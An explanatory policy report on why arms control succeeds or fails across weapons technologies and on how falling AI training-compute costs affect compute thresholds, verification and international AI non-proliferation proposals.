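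The best argument for the consensus rule is that it keeps the countries with the most advanced weapons in the negotiations. Supporters of a treaty could leave the CCW and write one by majority vote, as states did with the ban on cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China never joined that ban. Russell mentions the treaty against all nuclear tests, which the General Assembly adopted in 1996 after consensus talks had stalled. Thirty years later, it has not entered into force because several nuclear-armed states have not ratified it. A treaty on autonomous weapons might still create a stigma that affects countries outside it. It would not stop those countries from mass-producing the weapons, and the signatories of the 2015 open letter expected mass-produced weapons to end up on the black market.

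## What explains success and failure across the cases

The table compares the cases covered so far. "Strong states" are the governments that wrote each rule or could have blocked it.

| Case | Course of cost | Chokepoint | Military value to strong states | Ease of verification | What the denied states received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Equipment and DNA much cheaper, skill less so | None in 1972, DNA suppliers today | Doubtful | Very hard | A promise of access to biotechnology | Nearly universal ban, with Soviet and Iraqi cheating |
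| Chemical weapons | Cheap from the start | Some ingredients | Real in 1969, much lower by 1992 | Hard, but possible with inspectors | A promise of free trade in chemicals | Nearly universal ban, with Syrian cheating |
| Nuclear weapons | Enrichment much cheaper, whole programs still expensive | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Very high | Hard, but possible at declared sites | Civilian nuclear energy and a promise of disarmament | Nine nuclear states |
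| Long-range missiles | Still expensive | Engines and guidance | High | No inspections | Nothing, unless they joined | Delay |
| Drones | Steep fall | None for small ones | High | Very hard | Nothing, though other sellers stepped in | Rapid spread |
| Computers | Steep fall | A few makers, until the 1980s | High | Easy for supercomputers, hopeless for PCs | Higher limits every few years | Long delay, then failure |
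| Encryption and hacking tools | Copies almost free | None | High | Very hard | Exemptions for published code and research | Mostly failure |
| Autonomous weapons | Falling with drones and software | None | High | Very hard | Nothing, since no rule denies them yet | No binding rule |

Falling costs alone don't determine whether arms control succeeds. Poison gas had long been cheap when governments banned it and set up inspections, and nuclear weapons have spread slowly even though the centrifuge made enrichment much cheaper. Price seems to matter more for controls on supply. Exporters lost control of computers and drones once so many companies made them that buyers no longer needed any particular seller.

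Eight cases are too few to separate the causes, because a weapon without a chokepoint is usually also hard to verify and useful to armies. Vaynman and Volpe used a larger set of cases to isolate one cause, the nature of the technology.

### The dead zone

Any arms control agreement has to give each side enough information to catch cheating without exposing either side's other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe argue that two properties of a dual-use technology determine how hard this is.

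*Distinguishability* is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether military and civilian versions are made the same way, how armed forces deploy it, and how fast an owner could convert one version into the other. A battleship has heavy guns and armor that no freighter needs, so spies can recognize one from a distance. When the two uses look alike, inspectors have to get much closer to tell them apart.

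*Integration* is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. It is higher when the technology can do more jobs and when each additional unit costs less. High integration makes inspections dangerous for the country being inspected. Inspectors checking one kind of armed drone might learn the weaknesses of other drones, see what else is on the base, estimate how many drones the country's factories could make in a war, and pick up trade secrets.

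The two properties give four combinations:

| Military and civilian uses | Range of uses | Prediction | Episodes | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | Best prospects | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | Agreements with limited inspections or none | 16 | Warships, artillery |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | Agreements with intrusive inspections | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology |
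| Hard to tell apart | Wide | The "dead zone", with almost no agreements | 5 | Drones since 2006, cyber weapons, biotechnology since 1953 |

A technology is in the dead zone when an agreement to control it would need inspections that no government would accept. Technologies move towards the dead zone as they get cheaper, because armies and companies find more uses for them, and an inspector who checks one use then sees more of the others.

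The data cover 24 technologies that states have used as weapons, or to carry weapons, since the industrial revolution. These technologies account for 29 episodes because some changed category. Vaynman and Volpe checked their list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010, and used histories of failed negotiations to find technologies on which states had never agreed.

### Missiles and satellites

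In 1964 the United States proposed that the superpowers freeze their missile forces. American satellites had found the main Soviet launch sites, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for missiles and space flights. The Americans therefore asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the two kinds of rocket had become easy to tell apart, because missiles stood in underground silos while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from a few well-known sites. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits in 1972.

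*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) attributes the same change to better spy satellites. The later paper, which Vaynman also co-wrote, points to a 1971 American intelligence estimate that covers differences between the rockets at length. Both explanations can be right, since a sharper photograph helps only if there is a difference to see. But a freeze in 1964 would also have left the Soviet Union with far fewer missiles than the United States, a gap it had largely closed by 1972. It might therefore have refused the earlier proposal even if nobody could have mistaken a missile for a space rocket.

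Military and civilian uses of space became harder to separate after the 1960s. In that decade satellites did only a few jobs, and American analysts thought the Soviet Union would find it "extremely difficult to conceal" a program to put bombs in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans such bombs but does not provide for inspecting satellites. During the 1970s, armed forces came to depend on satellites for navigation and targeting, and companies began selling satellite services. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it.

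The superpowers tried and failed to agree on limits to anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. In the first talks, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans said they would never use it to attack satellites but struggled to find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, because systems built for other missions could also attack satellites. It added that inspections could reveal too much about American space programs.

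The United States and the Soviet Union signed missile treaties in 1979 and 1987, so bad relations alone don't explain their failure to ban anti-satellite weapons. Both also had reasons to want the weapons. The Soviet Union had already tested one, the United States was developing another, and from 1983 Reagan wanted a missile defence that might be partly based in space. A government that wants to keep a weapon has a reason to call a ban unverifiable. Carter administration officials also said in private that a ban would be hard to verify, which suggests that the worry was sincere, but this doesn't show that Reagan would have signed a ban he could verify.

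### Testing the theory

The Biological Weapons Convention is an agreement in the dead zone, but Vaynman and Volpe count it as support for their theory because its lack of verification made it flawed. If a missing treaty and a weak treaty both support the theory, only a strong treaty could count against it. The theory explains why members never managed to add inspections to the Convention, but not why they wanted a ban without them.

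The theory predicts modest prospects for arms control when a technology's uses are narrow and hard to tell apart. This prediction is also difficult to prove wrong. Three of the six episodes of this kind produced agreements, and Vaynman and Volpe treat two of the three failures, early firearms and hypersonic vehicles, as neutral because governments had other reasons not to want limits on them.

Vaynman and Volpe's data leave out anything that is neither a weapon nor a vehicle for one, including microprocessors, high-performance computers and cryptologic equipment. They argue that adding such things would make their theory look better, because most are widely used and hard to tell apart, and in their account no international agreement has limited them. This overlooks CoCom, whose members restricted computer sales to the Soviet bloc for decades. CoCom should count, because they include multilateral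 export controls among arms control agreements. The theory could probably explain CoCom, since supercomputers were once rare, expensive and easy to trace, but the data would then have to divide computers into several episodes, as they do rockets and satellites.

Scoring the technologies also takes judgement. Vaynman and Volpe classify military and civilian aircraft as easy to tell apart, but Coe and Vaynman describe governments between the world wars that gave up on limiting air forces because airliner factories could quickly switch to making bombers.

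The theory needs a qualification, because a falling price threatens verification mainly when armed forces keep finding new uses for the technology. Cheap drones became part of almost everything armies do. Cheap enrichment had no such effect, because armies found no new uses for nuclear weapons, so inspectors at an enrichment plant still learn little about a country's other forces. Chemicals are cheap and used throughout civilian industry, but armies left poison gas to specialist units, and governments accepted inspectors once they had protected trade secrets.

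The difficulty of telling peaceful and military programs apart can even be useful after a government cheats. Watson Institute's *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2021) summarizes political scientist Reid Pauly's argument that a government caught building a bomb can back down more easily if it can claim that its program was always peaceful.

Governments can also avoid the detection problem by banning a technology's civilian use as well, but few are willing to give that use up. Coe and Vaynman note that between the wars, the great powers could have made limits on armies much easier to check by banning all motor vehicles. The American plan of 1946 to forbid national enrichment plants, whatever their purpose, used the same logic at a time when hardly any country had such a plant to give up.

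Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone, and they suggest rules on how states use such technologies instead of limits on having them. They claim only that technology makes agreement easier or harder when other factors are equal, and those other factors turn out to matter a great deal.

### Giving up what has little value

A simpler explanation is that states give up weapons they don't much want. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), drawing on the strategist Colin Gray, ridicules the idea that hostile states will limit "the capabilities they deem critical to their political goals".

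Military value best explains why governments banned germ weapons in 1972 but kept chemical weapons for another twenty years. Nixon's advisers had called germ weapons nearly useless before he renounced them, so this explanation is not just hindsight. It also fits the talks on autonomous weapons, where no one had yet designed an inspection when the United States and Russia resisted a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues more generally for asking why adversaries would negotiate at all before asking how they could verify the result.

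A weapon's low value does not explain the missile treaties, because the superpowers valued their long-range missiles highly and still limited them. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) distinguishes three aims in such talks: disarmament, stability and advantage over the other side. A government may accept a limit on a valuable weapon because it fears an arms race, or because it expects the limit to hurt its rival more. Low value also does not explain why the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, since it then spent heavily on the weapons it had given up. Low value can explain why a state complies with a treaty, but a state that expects to get away with cheating may sign a ban on weapons it values.

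### Great powers acting together

Some critics see the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a cartel of countries that already had the bomb, while its defenders see a bargain that most countries accepted willingly. Coe and Vaynman's *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) argues that the treaty needed both coercion and voluntary compliance. The superpowers worked together to coerce the few states that held out, which was feasible only because most others complied voluntarily. They had become willing to do this after France and China got the bomb and turned into difficult allies. Coe and Vaynman also collected data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules, and concluded that the treaty had substantially reduced proliferation.

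The historian Leopoldo Nuti, in a review that appears in Maddux (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, disputes that the superpowers colluded mainly to discipline their allies. He thinks that the Soviet Union worried about West Germany all along, and that the United States stopped sharing nuclear weapons with its allies because Soviet missiles could now reach American cities. If Nuti is right, the superpowers still colluded, but more to avoid a war with each other. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, similarly describes Cold War arms control as a way for the superpowers to jointly contain challenges to their dominance, and says both feared these challenges could lead to war between them.

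Collusion between great powers explains the nuclear treaty better than it explains the other cases. It can't explain CoCom, which one superpower and its allies directed against the other, or drones, which the United States, China and Turkey compete to sell. It also implies that even great powers that cooperate fully would struggle to enforce a rule against cheap weapons that dozens of governments want and can easily buy, because coercion is practical only when there are few holdouts.

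The nuclear version may also be weakening. Bell et al. (2023) argue that the conditions that made American nonproliferation policy successful are all declining, and that Washington will have to offer more for each deal. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* attributes the weakening to growing rivalry between the United States, China and Russia.

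### When inspections endanger the inspected

Coe and Vaynman's 2019 paper makes the conflict between transparency and security precise with a model of two states. One might secretly build a weapon, and the other watches. Leaving out the discount for delay, an agreement deters cheating if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret program succeeds in a given period, *k* is the program's cost, and *G* is the cheat's gain if it gets the new weapon. *S* is the benefit of having an agreement, and τ is the chance that the other side detects a program that has not yet succeeded. The right-hand side is the cheat's expected gain. The left-hand side is its expected loss, since the cheat loses the agreement if the program succeeds and becomes known, or if monitors detect the program first.

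With invented values of *S* = 10, λ = 0.2 and *k* = 1, monitors need a 12.5% chance of catching the program if the weapon is worth 20, and a 62.5% chance if it is worth 40.

A state can raise the detection rate, τ, by admitting inspectors, but past some point the inspecting side learns so much that it would do better to attack or arm itself than to keep the agreement. If an agreement requires a detection rate above that point, it is impossible. The model also implies that if inspections revealed only whether each state was complying, two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting the weapon.

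Iraq in the 1990s is the clearest example. American intelligence had penetrated the inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programs also guarded Saddam, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without also learning how he was protected. Iraq kept obstructing inspectors after it had suspended the programs, and American officials took this as proof that it was still hiding something.

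Countries can sometimes agree on inspections that verify compliance while protecting military secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile factories "anytime, anywhere", but dropped the idea when it realized that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American plants. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty instead let American inspectors monitor the gate of one Soviet factory, using a sensor that could recognize a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

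The theory also fits the American rejection of biological inspections in 2001, which was partly about secrecy. It fits the original Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 poorly. Outsiders could barely monitor germ weapons, so under the theory, states should have agreed to a ban without inspections only if none of them was much tempted to cheat. The Soviet Union was tempted, but states made the agreement anyway. The theory also explains little about supply-side controls, which don't need the buyer's consent, or about private groups, which don't sign treaties.

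### The complaint about development

Countries restricted by these arrangements have objected to almost all of them on the grounds that controls on weapons also hold back a country's development. Developing countries raised this objection over vaccines and fermenters, Iran over chemicals, and India over rocket engines.

China took the complaint to the UN General Assembly in 2021 with a resolution called *Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses in the Context of International Security*. It expressed concern about "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries and urged states to promote peaceful cooperation without prejudice to their nonproliferation obligations. The Assembly adopted it that December by 78 votes to 53, with fewer than half of the UN's members in favor. China sponsored another version in 2022, which also passed despite the suppliers' opposition.

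The United States, European governments and other members of the supplier groups replied that the nuclear, chemical and biological treaties already protect peaceful uses. They also argued that export controls make trade possible, because companies and governments sell sensitive goods more readily when they trust that the buyer won't turn them into weapons. They suspected China of trying to weaken the supplier groups, most of which it does not belong to. (It applied to join the MTCR in 2004, and the members did not admit it.)

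The suppliers have a point about trust, since few countries would sell a reactor to a buyer that refused inspectors. But their argument is strongest where a buyer can earn access by accepting inspections, which the nuclear treaty allows and the MTCR does not. China's position also has a weakness, because China uses export licenses to decide for itself who gets its drone parts.

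## How fast AI capabilities become cheaper

The computing power needed to train an AI model to a given level of performance is falling faster than the United States had to raise its limit on computer exports. Estimates of the yearly decline range from a factor of 3 to 60. A government that wants to control AI by limiting computing power would need a very different plan at each end of that range.

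Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, until it performs well on a large body of text or other data. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The training reportedly cost up to $100 million.

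### What lowers the cost

AI capabilities become cheaper as chips get cheaper and programmers find ways to get the same result with less computation. Training a program to recognize photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, which cut the cost by a factor of four over that period. Better algorithms had a larger effect, halving the computation needed every nine months and cutting the cost by a factor of about 40. Together, these improvements explain most of the 200-fold drop.

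Developers can also copy a stronger model's abilities through distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT and took 3% as much computing to train. That 3% excludes the computing needed to train BERT in the first place. Distillation therefore helps followers catch up but is much less useful to a developer who is already ahead.

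The cheapest way to get an AI capability is to use an *open-weight model*, which is a model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The user pays nothing for the training, and the developer cannot take the model back.

Epoch AI found that from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models lagged behind the best models of any kind by an average of four months. To measure the lag, it took each day's best open-weight model and counted back to the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average rises to six months if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher than the model it is catching. An earlier Epoch study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months.

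The true lag is probably longer. Leading companies don't always release their best models, and developers of open-weight models seem to tune them more heavily to public tests. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found a lag of about seven months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs. A slightly newer comparison, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI* (2026), found in June that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched an OpenAI model released 3.4 months earlier. Even an eight-month lag would leave little time for diplomacy. The Biological Weapons Convention took more than three and a half years to get from the first British proposal to signature.

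### Who gets a capability first

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown, separates two effects of cheaper training. Under the *access effect*, more people can afford to train a model as good as last year's best. Under the *performance effect*, a company that spends as much as it did last year gets a better model than before. Leading companies benefit from the performance effect and have also increased their spending. OpenAI paid at least $4.6 million for the computing that trained GPT-3 in 2020, a small fraction of the reported cost of GPT-4.

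Large developers will therefore usually be the first to train a model with a new dangerous ability, such as finding security flaws in software. Smaller companies will be able to do it later, and individuals later still. A government that watches a handful of companies could learn of most dangers before they spread and use that time to prepare.

The interval is more useful if a better model can defend against a worse one. In computer security it often might, because the leader can find and fix flaws before others find them with weaker models. In biology, though, even a very capable model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one, as Pilz, Heim and Brown point out. The leaders can also have little room left to improve. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and after that everyone else could catch up.

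Some dangerous tools have never required a large developer to build them. Training AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-3. A government that monitored only the largest training runs would miss a biological design tool of that size.

### The estimates and why they differ

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the results of 179 models on 38 tests to place all the models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as follows:

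C = k log F + b

Here *k* measures how much extra computing helps, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms and data. If *b* rises, a developer can reach the same capability *C* with less computing *F*. Comparisons of larger and smaller models that Meta had trained by the same recipe gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

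The weak point is *k*, which is estimated from twelve models in three families. Data from one family alone give a factor of 4 a year, and data from another give 20. With statistical error included, the range is from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the race to build superhuman AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, uses a simpler method. For each of several scores on a widely used index, Scher looked up the least computing power anyone had needed to reach it, then measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline was a factor of 16 a year. An average that gave more weight to the scores he trusted was 57, which he rounds to 60. After considering other research, he guesses 20 overall,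 with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

Scher, who wanted to know how quickly followers catch up, includes distilled models, while Ho and colleagues, who wanted to know how quickly training methods improve, tried to leave them out. Arms control is mainly concerned with followers, who will copy from stronger models whenever they can, so Scher's question is more relevant. But his answer is less reliable. Only a few models determine the trend at each score, and the results for individual scores range from about 2 to 30,000. He also always picks the model with the lowest estimated compute, which favors estimates that are too low. Newer models may score well partly because their developers prepared them for the tests.

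The two sides disagree less than their headline figures suggest. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released in September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher predicted that within a year someone would match its score on a capability index with 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth as much. A critic who had called his method unreliable predicted 3 × 10²³, about a thirteenth. The deadline has passed, but current scores can't show whether either prediction came true because the index has changed. DeepSeek's model scored 65.9 on the old version, while yaroslavvb reports that by June 2026 the best closed model scored only 60 on a newer one.

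*The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's 2026 survey of the research for Epoch AI, gives a best guess that AI capabilities become 10 times cheaper each year, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. Ho's 2024 estimate was 3, but it excluded everything developers do to a model after its initial training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites two figures close to that earlier estimate, a guess of about 4 from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of 3 based on what companies charge to run their models.

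Ho doubts that new algorithms alone could produce a tenfold gain every year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times more efficient than those of GPT-2, which appeared almost six years earlier, yet the two designs are fairly similar. He credits much of the improvement to better training data. Some of the improvement may also depend on scale. In one set of experiments, the design behind modern language models needed about a sixth as much computing as an older design in small training runs, and about a twenty-sixth as much in runs thirty times larger. If that pattern continues, the biggest developers will save the most, and small groups will catch up more slowly than the average rate suggests.

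### Compute limits in law

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less. A much lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, helps determine whether the Act's basic rules for general-purpose models apply, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). An American executive order of 2023 required developers to report training above 10²⁶ FLOP, but the government has since revoked it. California adopted the same number in a 2025 law.

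Developers can estimate training compute in two ways. The usual rule for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each one, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it would be just over. (Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and only that part counts.)

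The other way is to multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the time they ran and the share of that speed they achieved. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's report on its own models, gives an example. In one stage, 16 chips, each with a top speed of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, ran for about three hours at 30% of that speed, which comes to 1.15 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

The EU threshold is supposed to change as the technology does, but the political pressure has been to raise it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to spare their own companies. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026), he expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ within months and reported that the Commission had not committed to a change. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*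 (2026) cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10²⁶.

Whether a computing threshold for AI models should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the Act's threshold as a way to capture the most advanced current models. Leading developers use more computing every year, so a threshold with that purpose has to rise. If the purpose is to catch every model able to help with a biological weapon, for example, the threshold has to fall, because developers need less computing each year to build such a model.

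### What happens to a fixed limit

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, and the requirement falls by a factor of *r* every year. It will reach *F* FLOP after log(10²⁶/*F*) / log *r* years. The table gives the results for the rates above.

| Estimate | Yearly fall | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough | Time until 10²³ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
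| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Ho, 2026 | 10 times | 1 year | 3 years |
| Scher, median | 16 times | 10 months | 2.5 years |
| Scher, weighted average | 60 times | 7 months | 1.7 years |

A training compute limit of 10²⁶ operations would fail almost at once, because a developer could soon train the same model with slightly less. A limit of 10²⁵ would work for seven months to two years. After that, the government would have to lower it by the same factor every year.

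A fixed limit on training compute already covers one model but not a more capable one. GPT-4 is above the European threshold and scores 126 on Epoch AI's index of capability. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model from December 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, less than half the threshold, but scores 146. Regulators who looked only at compute would presume that GPT-4 is riskier.

Lowering the limit would cover many developers who pose no danger. The larger model described in *Thomson* took about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 88,000 hours on a single modern chip. If a chip rents for $4 an hour, that costs about $350,000, which many companies and some universities could afford. Meta's Llama 2-13B, a modest open-weight model from 2023, took 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. At a limit of 10²³, developers of all such models would have to apply for licences or accept monitoring, much as ordinary office computers would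 have needed export licences under the old speed limits. Officials would spend most of their time on harmless projects. A malicious developer would also have more small data centres in which to train models undetected.

*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that limits on computing would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Nobody knows how far the computing requirement can fall, and the yearly rates come from only a few years of data, so the later dates in the table are much less certain than the earlier ones.

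### Better answers without more training

Many newer models reason through a problem in steps before they answer, and a user can also run a model many times and keep the best result. Both methods make a model more capable without new training. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests, but did not measure, that a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length. Epoch AI reports a rough estimate that early reasoning models saved about a factor of ten in training compute on some science and mathematics tests. That is more than a year's ordinary progress if the compute needed falls sixfold a year.

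The European threshold and the revoked American order both left out the computing used to run a finished model. Running a model costs money each time, which favors whoever owns the most chips. Scher doubts that the expense would deter a serious attacker, and cites research in which a working program for breaking into a computer cost about $24 in model use. Governments could limit this computing too, but the rule would cover every chatbot user, and regulators would have to judge what each one was doing.

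### What inspectors could check

A large training run is hard to hide. With the chips and the 30% efficiency in *Thomson*'s example, 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 17,000 chips running for 100 days. The chips would need tens of megawatts of power, a cooling system and fast connections between them. A few companies make nearly all such chips, so governments could keep a register of who owns them. Developers could declare large runs in advance, and inspectors could compare the declarations with the register, the power use and the data centre's logs. Special hardware might eventually certify how much work a chip had done without revealing what the work was.

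These methods become less effective as the compute requirement falls. At the same efficiency, 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 170 chips and 10²³ takes 17, which would fit in an ordinary server room. Centrifuges similarly made uranium enrichment easier to hide. A developer could also divide a large training run among several sites or companies, or start from someone else's open-weight model and do only the last part of the training. Regulators mostly have to take developers' word for their compute totals. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, neither the EU nor the United States set up an independent technical way to check them.

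### Daley's feedback loop

Better monitoring technology could also make an agreement harder to reach, according to *Proving the Negative* (2026) by Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada. Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size and let monitors check it. Both could keep developing AI, but neither would be taken by surprise.

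Arms control inspections often reveal more than whether a country is complying, and Daley thinks AI makes this worse. From a series of reports on chip use, an analyst could work out how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable a country's data centres are and how quickly it could mobilize them in a crisis. AI tools would help the analyst combine those reports with satellite images, job advertisements and trade records. A government also has to expect its rival to store the data and analyze it later with better tools. AI tools therefore make it easier to detect a forbidden run but riskier to let monitors in.

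Daley describes a loop in which governments that fear spying give monitors less information, which leaves more doubt about whether anyone is cheating. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. He compares this with the 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Scientists could estimate how likely a hidden test was, but only politicians could decide how much risk to accept. Opponents of a ban emphasized that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity, which was possible but difficult.

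Daley proposes three remedies:

- Monitoring systems should separate the fact that inspectors need from everything else, and let the inspected country check what they collected and kept. He calls this "filterability".
- Experts whom both sides trust should test possible ways to cheat and publish how likely each is to work, without publishing instructions. Opponents would then find it harder to treat every imaginable trick as a fatal flaw.
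- The two countries should test monitoring equipment together before they negotiate. Scientists did this for two decades before the 1996 test ban treaty, but AI would need much shorter rounds.

He also wants monitoring during training, because a warning is of little use once the developer has finished and copied the model.

Daley's worry about leaks is persuasive, but he does not show how much monitoring would add to what each country already learns from satellites and spies. Large data centres, for example, are visible from space. The sensor at the Soviet missile factory also shows that a narrow enough measurement can satisfy both sides, though counting the operations in a secret program would be harder. Daley admits that nobody has shown filterability would work against a hostile state. His proposal also depends on both countries wanting a warning more than they want to surprise each other.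 A government that expected a short lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to sign.

### How low an international limit would go

Some proposals go further than Daley and would ban the largest training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set numerical limits. The table lists them by lead author. The limits on computing speed apply to a whole cluster of connected chips.

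| | Scher | Al Ramiah | Miotti | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training banned above | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Training licensed or monitored above | 10²² FLOP | – | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Clusters banned above | – | – | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | 10²⁰ FLOP per second |
| Clusters licensed or monitored above | 16 H100 chips | – | 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second |

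The limits in these bans differ by a factor of a thousand. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP is twice Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, a very large model from 2025, so it would have had little effect on the industry that year. Scher's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is below the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.2 and would have banned the training of most leading models since 2023. He and his colleagues would also ban more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model, which would stop developers from getting around the main limit by starting with an open-weight model. These low limits fit Scher's belief that compute requirements fall about twentyfold a year.

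Even these limits would work only temporarily. An H100, a common AI chip of 2023, can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Sixteen of them, working at 40% of full speed, would do about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, so an unmonitored cluster of that size would need five years to reach the ban. But if the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold every year, then after about three and a half years the same cluster could produce, with one year of training, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. If it fell sixtyfold every year, that point would come after about eighteen months. To keep the limit effective, governments would have to lower it again or slow the research that reduces the compute needed for training, and much of that research consists of ideas that anyone can publish.

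## The dispute over denying dangerous AI capabilities to others

A future AI model may be able to help a small group make a pathogen or shut down a power grid. Governments could try to keep such models away from anyone likely to misuse them, or they could assume that the models will spread and prepare hospitals, computer networks and other likely targets. They can do some of both, but restrictions that keep a model from attackers may also keep it from people who would use it for defence.

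### The case for denial

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argues for AI non-proliferation. It treats rival states and terrorists as separate problems. The three expect the leading AI powers to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that might give one of them dominance, using methods that could range from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Terrorists may not fear retaliation, so the aim is to keep dangerous AI capabilities out of their hands. Since terrorists could target both the United States and China, the two countries have a reason to cooperate on this even while they compete, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

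Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose three measures, the first of which borrows from nuclear safeguards. Governments would track advanced AI chips the way inspectors track uranium and plutonium. They would license exports, record resales and check that the chips were still where their owners said they were. Chips might eventually have built-in features that confirm their location or stop unauthorized buyers from using them.

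This comparison works best at the start of the supply chain, because very few companies can make advanced chips, much as very few countries could once enrich uranium. It works less well after the sale, because ordinary businesses buy AI chips by the million and the chips give off no radiation for an inspector to detect. The IAEA has for decades counted 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, whereas the number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability falls every year.

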